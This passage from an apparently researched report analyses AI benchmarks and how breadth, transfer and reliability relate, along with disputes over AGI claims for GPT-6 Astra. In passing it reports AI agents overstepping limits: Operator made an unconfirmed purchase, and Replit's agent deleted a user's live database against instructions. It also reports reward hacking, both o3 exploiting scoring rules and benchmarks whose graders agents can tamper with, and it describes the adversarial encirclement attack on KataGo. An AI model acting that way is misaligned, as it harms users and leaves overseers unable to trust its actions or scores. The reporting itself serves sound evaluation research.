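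Inconsistency can be a problem in itself when an organisation has to treat people alike. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes how ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question in 2024 and got differing, incorrect answers. But variation is useful in a writing assistant, because someone looking for ideas doesn't want the same story every time.

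A human check also works only if the agent waits for it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The software around an agent can prevent this by blocking a payment or deletion until a person approves it, so the check doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions.

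## Whether gains in one dimension bring gains in the others

Breadth, transfer and reliability do not always rise together. Several well-known AI systems have been very strong in one dimension and weak in another, so developers cannot assume that improving one will improve the other two, and evaluators cannot reliably infer the rest from measuring one. There is some evidence that the three tend to rise together, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

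### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explains the pattern. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI models' benchmark scores. Their main tool is factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations between scores.

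Suppose a large number of models take tests of arithmetic (A), reading (R) and coding (C). Arithmetic and reading scores have a correlation of 0.72, arithmetic and coding 0.63, and reading and coding 0.56. If one factor explains all three figures, each is the product of two loadings, where a test's loading $\lambda$ is its own correlation with the factor. The loading of the arithmetic test then follows from the three correlations:

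$$\lambda_A^2 = \frac{r_{AR} \times r_{AC}}{r_{RC}} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

Its loading is therefore 0.9, and dividing gives loadings of 0.8 for reading and 0.7 for coding. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of scores between models) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

Many AI studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, including variance specific to one test. For the same three tests, the first component captures 76% of the variance, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

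A high percentage also doesn't prove that one factor is enough. With three tests, a single factor has three loadings to choose and three correlations to match, so it can nearly always match them exactly. With twelve tests, it has only 12 loadings to match 66 correlations and may fit badly. Researchers check this with measures of fit, some of which should be at least 0.95 by convention.

### The general factor in language models

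In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. But that factor alone fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.81 on a measure of fit. An acceptable fit also required a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three further links between similar tests.

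Some of these tests were close to duplicates. Scores in European and American history, for example, correlated at 0.97. Such overlap strengthens a general factor without showing that ability extends to a wider range of tasks. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests were narrower than those used on people and included no spatial problems.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the basic skill of predicting the next word. The three factors explained 82% of the variance, but the fit was again poor. Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). This is one of the few signs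 in such data that a change can improve one ability and damage another. However, the models date from between 2020 and early 2023, and people no longer judge chatbots by next-word prediction.

Later studies have mostly found one dominant dimension. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to 77 openly available models that had not been instruction-tuned. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis on 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) had complete results for only 19 models but followed them over time.

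| | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the first dimension | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Factor analysis |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | Principal components |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | Factor analysis |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Principal components |

The study by Ruan and colleagues is the most persuasive of these because the researchers made predictions. They fitted their formula to weaker models, then used it to predict how stronger ones would do on harder tasks. They also published predictions before newer models came out and later checked them. They could predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent from simple benchmark scores and models weaker than GPT-3.5. Within a family of similar models, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computation used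 in training, so more computation raised many abilities at once.

Krakauer argues that the general factor may now be splitting. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is far too few to establish a trend.

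Krakauer's other evidence for separate abilities is weaker than it looks, because his method itself produces negative correlations. He subtracted the first component from scores on five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But when all the benchmarks have similar weights on the first component, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the leftover scores vary equally across the five benchmarks, their average correlation must be $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$, almost exactly what he found.

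Studies also disagree on the number of factors because they use different tests. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that factor analysis works only if the tests cover most of the relevant abilities, a condition that took psychologists decades to meet for people. It can't discover an ability that none of the tests measures. Because these studies use one average score per benchmark, they provide evidence about breadth but don't show whether a model repeats its successes or how much worse it does on unfamiliar tasks.

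### Epoch's index and a second dimension

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses the general factor as the basis of a single rating, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which places models and benchmarks on one scale so that evaluators can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

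$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on the ARC-AGI benchmark but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with about the same difficulty and a gentler slope. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

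This formula has a slope for each benchmark but only one number for each model, so it can't show that one model is more uneven than another. If two benchmarks have the same difficulty, slope and amount of noise, a model that scores 50% on both will get about the same rating as a model that scores 80% on one and 20% on the other. The 2021 measure of generality has a separate term for unevenness, and in its maze test that term was almost unrelated to capability.

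A single number still summarises the data well. According to Epoch AI, the median rank correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, between different types. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it, although its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

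Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what the index leaves out. In a larger and more varied set of benchmarks than the earlier studies used, the first component explained only about half the variance. A second, much weaker component gave positive weight to tasks that require acting on a computer and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". This component's statistical significance is borderline, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and agents.

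### Accuracy on the line

Evidence that accuracy and robustness rise together comes mainly from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on images like those in their training data with their accuracy on images from a different source, such as the same kinds of animal photographed by other cameras, or satellite pictures from later years. The task stays the same but the surroundings and the examples change, so the comparison tests both robustness and what Chollet calls local generalization.

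Across many models, accuracy on the familiar images predicted accuracy on the shifted ones very closely. The points lay near a straight line once the researchers had stretched both scales so that going from 98% to 99% counted for more than going from 50% to 51%. The line has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a + b \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$, a model with 80% accuracy on familiar images gets 63% on shifted ones. A model with 90% gets 78%, and one with 95% gets 87%. The better model is better on both sets and loses less, yet still makes more than twice as many mistakes on the shifted images as on the familiar ones.

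The relationship held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of small pictures and for recognising cancer in tissue samples from a new hospital. So a developer can't assume that it holds for a new kind of shift without testing several models.

More varied training data can make a model more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images than its score on a standard test would predict. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, it scored about 76%, the same as a conventional model trained on ImageNet itself. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60% and the conventional model 25%. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested several possible causes of this advantage separately and concluded that the variety of the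 training images mattered far more than the captions or the number of images.

This is good evidence that variety in training improves robustness. However, internet images include plenty of sketches, so the sketches may not have differed much from CLIP's training data. If so, variety works by making more conditions familiar, and the benefit may not extend to conditions the data doesn't cover.

### Correlations across models and abilities within one

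Benchmark scores in two fields could rise together even if gains in one don't cause gains in the other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age. Suppose a company trains each new model separately on law and on programming, with more data for both every year. Four successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in law, and 25%, 45%, 65% and 85% in programming, so the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. But if the company gives the latest model extra programming practice, its programming score may rise to 95% while its law score stays at 80%.

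Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date by subtracting each benchmark's upward trend over time. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain part of the general factor but not most of it. But models released in the same month differ in size and budget, which can raise or lower all their scores together. Epoch AI also warns that correlations will be higher between benchmarks that have results from many years of models, because a 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model on nearly everything.

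A general factor can appear without a common cause if tests draw on overlapping skills, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. If there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses a random 60 of them, two tests will share about 36 skills, and the expected correlation between their scores is $36/60 = 0.6$. A factor analysis would produce a strong general factor even though the skills are unrelated.

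Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs success on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers must improve each ability separately, and do so because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because models built for coding turned out unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though companies might spend the money even if each purchase helped with many other tasks.

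A model's performance can also be very uneven even when its scores in different areas are strongly correlated across models. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many distinct ideas as they could produce. Scores for general and scientific questions had a correlation of 0.76, so one accounts for only 58% of the variance in the other. Stronger models also varied more from question to question. Part of this is arithmetic, because the test sets no upper limit and a model that averages 30 ideas has more room to vary than one that averages three. But the strongest models still gave very few ideas on some questions, so a higher average hadn't removed their weak spots.

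To find out whether gains in one dimension bring gains in another, researchers need to change a single system or test it outside its usual conditions, as several have done.

### Gato

In 2022 Reed and colleagues at DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They trained it on 604 tasks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. This was unusually broad for the time, though the threshold was low.

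To test transfer, the researchers held four tasks out of Gato's training and gave pretrained networks a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training helped with some of them, including assembling parts with a simulated robot arm. But on the Atari game *Boxing*, a network without any earlier training did at least as well, even though Gato's training had included many other Atari games. Gato also couldn't learn a new task from examples in its input alone, because recordings of demonstrations were too long to fit, so the researchers had to retrain it for each new task.

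Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by later standards, and its weak transfer no longer represents what broad training can do. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. In tests at several laboratories that had little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods. GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games without any retraining. Gato's result still shows that training on hundreds of tasks didn't guarantee help with a new task, even a similar one.

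### Go programs and unusual play

KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and this attacker won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo is superhuman. But ordinary amateurs can defeat the attacker. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't treat the ring as in danger until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who later worked with the group, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

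The rules and the aim of the game had not changed, so this was a failure of reliability. No number of games against ordinary opponents would have revealed it, because such opponents almost never play this way. An opponent searching for a weakness is a much harsher test than everyday variation, and the result is weak evidence of how often KataGo would lose to someone who simply plays to win.

In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix the problem: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some versions could resist the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won between 78% and 91% of games, mostly with new forms of the same encirclement. KataGo had learned to answer particular attacks but had not learned the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured, and this poor transfer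 was one cause of its poor reliability.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis combine high reliability with deliberately limited breadth. Engineers specify the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself, known as its operational design domain. In a study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Kusano and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, which operates the taxis, estimated that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, and serious crashes are so rare that the estimate has a wide margin of error, but few other AI systems have such a long record in public use.

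Before opening to the public in a new city, Waymo has usually mapped the streets in detail, driven them with a specialist at the wheel, and given rides to its own employees. Much of the driving skill may transfer, since pedestrians and traffic lights are similar in most American cities. Driving in snow or on the left side of the road requires more new learning.

Even if a self-driving system's skill transfers completely to a new city, the evidence of its reliability doesn't. Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than American drivers. After $n$ miles without a death, the highest plausible death rate is about $3/n$, which falls to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when $n$ is about 275 million. Operators can't collect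 that record separately in every city, so they must assume that results from elsewhere still apply and use a smaller local test to look for signs that they don't.

Conditions can also change within a familiar city. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and a number of Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said the cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and a surge in these requests caused delays. The service failed even though, by Waymo's account, each car had the necessary skill.

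### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that even models built in the same way can differ in reliability. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. The training data doesn't determine which of these models a developer gets.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same data and settings, changing only the random numbers that set each copy's starting point and the order of the data. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the standard test, but the spread in their accuracy was more than ten times as large when the researchers pixelated the images. The researchers found a similar problem in networks that look for eye disease in retinal photographs. Networks that were equally accurate on photographs from familiar cameras differed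 noticeably in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training.

This result is compatible with accuracy on the line, because differences of a few points barely affect the overall pattern across models that range from 60% to 95% accuracy. But the correlation can't help a hospital choose between two networks with equal test scores, because it predicts the same performance for both.

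These were small classifiers with narrow training. Today's large models learn from far more varied data, which should rule out many of the worst alternatives. It can't rule out all of them, because developers still select models mainly by average score, and two models with the same average can have different weaknesses.

### Larger models that avoid fewer questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more instructable language models had become less reliable. They compared early and later members of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They scored each response as right, wrong or avoiding the question.

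The later models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and many of their additional answers were wrong. Suppose an early model answers 30% of questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and avoids 50%, while a later one answers 60% correctly, gets 35% wrong and avoids 5%. The later model is more accurate but also gives more wrong answers. It may do more harm if users can't recognise the mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues found that people often accepted wrong answers as correct.

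The study also found that the models improved most on hard questions, and that every model family made errors at every level of difficulty, so users couldn't assume that even easy questions were safe. The later models were generally less sensitive to the wording of a question, though wording still affected them in some cases. By this report's definitions, they had become more robust but less likely to hold back when they didn't know the answer.

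The decline that Zhou and colleagues observed turned out to depend on training and was not an unavoidable result of making models larger. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, at 22%, but it abstained on 52% and got only 26% wrong. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would favor o4-mini, which made nearly three times as many mistakes.

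### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

In an appendix to their study, Rabanser and colleagues argue against simply raising accuracy and expecting reliability to follow. They accept that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and that it would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated complete confidence. But they consider this irrelevant in practice because the best agents still fail on many realistic tasks. They expect such failures to continue for the foreseeable future because researchers will keep making benchmarks harder.

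The more successes in a row users need, the closer to perfect a system must be. The table gives the lower and upper limits on pass^k for four average success rates. The lower limit applies when failures are spread evenly over all tasks, and the upper limit applies when they are concentrated on particular tasks.

| Average success rate | All 8 attempts succeed | All 100 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
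| 80% | 17–80% | 0–80% |
| 95% | 66–95% | 1–95% |
| 99% | 92–99% | 37–99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2–99.9% | 90–99.9% |

Average accuracy of 80% is a poor guide to how consistently a system succeeds on all eight attempts at the same task, but at 99% the average is so close a guide that measuring consistency separately would add little. Over 100 attempts, however, a 99% average is compatible with consistency anywhere from 37% to 99%, so an airline that handles the same request hundreds of times a day would still need to know where the failures occur.

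Part of the reply is weaker than it appears, because most jobs don't keep getting harder the way new benchmarks do. If an agent's work stays the same while models improve, its accuracy can approach 100%, and its inconsistency will then shrink even if no one has worked on it. The objection is therefore right about consistency on a fixed and fairly easy job.

Even perfect accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee robustness, because a model can answer every question correctly as written and still fail when someone rewords them. Only perfect accuracy under all the conditions the model will meet would guarantee robustness, and measuring that requires testing for it. The Go program KataGo would have had a nearly perfect record against human professionals the day before someone discovered that encirclement could beat it.

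The measurements by Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that gains in one dimension don't automatically bring gains in the others. Overall reliability rose little over 24 months. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often didn't. Models that reason before answering were mostly more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. On GAIA, an agent's robustness had no systematic relationship with task difficulty, so the ability to solve hard tasks didn't guarantee that an agent could cope with changed conditions on easy ones.

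### How strong each link is

The best-supported link is between success on one familiar kind of task and success on another. It appears in every large set of benchmark results, and researchers have used it to predict the scores of models that didn't yet exist. Within model families, it results from the amount of computation used in training. But this link is within breadth, so a buyer can learn little from it about transfer or reliability.

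Good evidence shows that more accurate image models are, on average, more robust to some kinds of natural change. The link is weaker for language-model agents, and higher accuracy doesn't protect against rare conditions or deliberate attacks. Variety in the training data has stronger support than accuracy as a cause of robustness, because Fang and colleagues changed the training data and saw robustness change with it.

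Breadth sometimes leads to transfer. Training on many robots helped with each one, and training in several school subjects can improve performance in mathematics. But the benefit depends heavily on the tasks, as Gato's result on *Boxing* and the uneven gains from reinforcement learning both show. The number of tasks a system can do is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform on a new one.

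The link from transfer to reliability has the least evidence. KataGo's defences suggest that a system that learned general lessons from its defeats would be harder to beat the same way twice. But tests of learning rarely check whether a system can repeat its success. ARC Prize's published scores for GPT-6 Astra each come from a single run, so they can't show whether the model would master the same game if it started again.

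## How single scores distort benchmarks and capability claims

People who look up an AI system's score usually want to know things like whether it could do their own work or whether they could stop checking its answers. The first question is often about transfer and the second about reliability, but most published scores are averages over a fixed list of tasks. Readers therefore infer the answers from these averages, and four faulty inferences are common among both promoters and sceptics of AI.

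### Four faulty inferences

Success in many subjects doesn't show that a system is ready for new ones. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. They concluded from the breadth and depth of its abilities that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI. They had invented many of the problems to rule out memorised answers, and they described clear weaknesses in planning. But their argument relied heavily on breadth, which was a poor guide to how the model would handle changed rules. GPT-4 got most sums in base 9 wrong, and its successor GPT-4o failed nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

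Passing one unfamiliar test does not establish general ability. When OpenAI announced o3's results on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, some commentators took them as a sign that AGI had arrived. The version OpenAI released the next year solved about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 3% of those in ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format.

A single success is weak evidence that a system is dependable. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AI had achieved AGI. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. One success anywhere would satisfy this definition. If each of 100,000 agents had one chance in 10,000 of creating such an app, at least one would almost certainly succeed, even though any particular agent would almost certainly fail. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents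 building a company like Nvidia at zero. He didn't claim more than the single success, but many people who hear that AGI exists will expect a system they can rely on.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin had spent about a week building an application with Replit's AI coding agent and had written enthusiastically about it. The agent then deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The week of useful work had shown that the agent could often do what he asked, but not how often it would do something disastrous.

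Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat a failure as proof that an ability is absent. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, asked whether the paper was a knockout blow. The AI researcher Alex Lawsen replied that listing all 32,767 moves for a 15-disc tower would exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a program that would solve the 15-disc tower, they wrote one. His reply explains why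 failures on the largest puzzles revealed little about reasoning, but not why some models also failed on towers small enough to fit within their limits.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the world's most intelligent but doesn't call it AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

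The term "AGI" mattered more until April because OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached it, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts. After that clause was removed, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's charter still defines AGI in more testable terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

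Brockman's argument was mainly about breadth. He linked the start of the AGI era to computer use, meaning a model's ability to operate ordinary programs as a person does (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). A model that can do this can at least attempt most office work. Earlier that year, he told an interviewer that AGI would still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. Astra's results fall short of that. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that awards partial credit, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that span several applications.

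Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". His post, printed in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra. It gave no definition or test result, so the claim didn't rest on breadth, transfer or reliability. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that he didn't mention his billion-dollar company this time. Huang had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

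ARC Prize judged Astra by transfer, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra had learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most of the people who completed them, but small games with fixed rules cover very little of "any skill". ARC Prize therefore declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When OpenAI declared the AGI era, the reasons Brockman gave reporters had more to do with computer use than with Astra's score of 99.9%. TNW presented the score as OpenAI's basis for the declaration, which would have meant inferring general ability from one test.

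Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier drawn up a list of ten achievements to make AGI concrete. The list includes writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might meet one or two of the ten.

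The list mostly tests breadth at a high threshold, although the video game tests transfer. The list is supposed to capture the abilities of a well-educated adult, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Forrester similarly objects that several items look more like superintelligence than AGI. A system could therefore fail most of the list and still match a well-educated adult.

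Marcus made a stronger argument before Astra's release, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that success on fixed sets of tasks can't establish it. The logic is sound, but they also wrote that they saw no evidence that AI had met the original standards. Astra's success at unfamiliar games has since provided some evidence of transfer, though only within a narrow format.

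Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, brought reliability into the dispute when he told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI. He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It moved them, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This was one person's experience of one task, with the model before Astra, but a test that recorded only whether the playlists were moved would have counted the attempt as a success.

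Much of the evidence on the two sides is compatible. A model can operate most office software, learn small games efficiently and still need supervision. Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on which abilities the definition requires, and Huang's post didn't define the term.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

Astra averaged 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW reports large changes in individual results. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model gives false answers, fell from 92% to 51%. Its rating for long pieces of knowledge work rose by about 80 Elo points, enough to win about 61% of direct comparisons with Sol. Its rating on another set of economically important tasks fell by roughly as much.

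A model can improve greatly on the tests its developer publishes and get worse on others, so the flat average is compatible with OpenAI's account of the model, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says the two conflict. The article also mentions lower results in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The average doesn't help a company choose between models, because one that mainly needs a model to read long contracts might do better to keep Sol, whereas one that needs fewer invented facts has a good reason to switch.

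Averages can hide differences in reliability and transfer just as easily, as in the example of three very different systems that all scored 50%.

### The best of several results

According to a note under OpenAI's table of results, each score is the highest achieved at any effort setting. Before the launch, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page gave 99.9%. These figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort respectively, so the higher one is apparently the best of six runs.

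Here the difference is tiny, but reporting the best result can inflate scores that are further from 100%. Suppose a model is equally good at six settings and random error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the six results will be about 2.5 points too high on average. If one setting is actually better, reporting its score is reasonable, since users can choose it too. But a single run at each setting isn't enough to tell a better setting from random error.

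Reporting pass@k instead of the single-attempt rate has a larger effect. OpenAI reports both for SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Reporting only the second figure would have hidden that Astra fails about one task in eight when it gets a single attempt. Comparing the two figures also helps show how reliable a model is. Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had the same independent chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four, so most of its failures were on tasks it kept failing.

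*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) first reported that some of OpenAI's figures changed after publication. TNW's account of her findings gives several examples. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, had its score on a set of very hard mathematics problems cut from 87.8% to 78% before it settled at 83%. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test doubled to 11.5%, at a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell.

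Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy described the practice as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that figures routinely change in the last hours before a launch because the model, settings and grading are still changing. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. It isn't possible to tell from the changes alone which explanation is right, and some of them favoured Anthropic. But a reader who saw only one version of the page couldn't have known that the figures varied this much.

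### Unstated harnesses

A model's coding score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) reports the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real faults in public software projects. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Competing models often differ by less than that, so a ranking that mixes harnesses may reflect the harnesses more than the models.

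OpenAI discloses many such differences in its launch table, but only in footnotes. The ARC-AGI-3 row has the same mismatched comparison of Astra with Sol that appeared in news coverage, but with a note that Astra used a harness with two changed settings. On a coding benchmark, Astra received extra instructions about avoiding unnecessary files. The Claude scores on a technical drawing test came from a modified version of the test that Anthropic had described.

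An unstated harness also makes it hard to tell which dimension improved. If the new harness retries failed steps, the gain may be in reliability. If it preserves the model's memory, the model may gain breadth by finishing long tasks it used to lose track of. If its designers added advice about the test, the score may rise with no gain on other work.

Live Science says that rival developers can't access the harness behind Astra's 99.9% score, while TNW says that the harness uses documented features any developer can call. Even if TNW is right, a customer who connects Astra to an existing product without those features may get a noticeably weaker agent than the one tested.

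### Points without solutions

A high score may also come from a fault in the test. In April 2026, Wang, Mang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and GAIA. Their automated system found ways to get high scores on all eight, and nearly perfect scores on most, without solving the tasks. Some tests let an agent interfere with the software that graded it. Others left the answers where an agent could find them, or checked outputs only superficially.

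Flaws like these can inflate measures of breadth, transfer and reliability all at once. An agent that can fool the marking software appears to solve every task, however unfamiliar, on every attempt. Repeating the test wouldn't expose the problem, because the trick would keep working.

The Berkeley researchers set out to break the tests, so their audit doesn't show that published scores came from cheating. But models do sometimes exploit scoring rules without being asked to. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had done so in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could see how the research tasks were scored. The risk therefore varies greatly between tests, and evaluators have to read records of the attempts to find out how much of a score came from exploiting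 the rules.

### What benchmarks claim to measure

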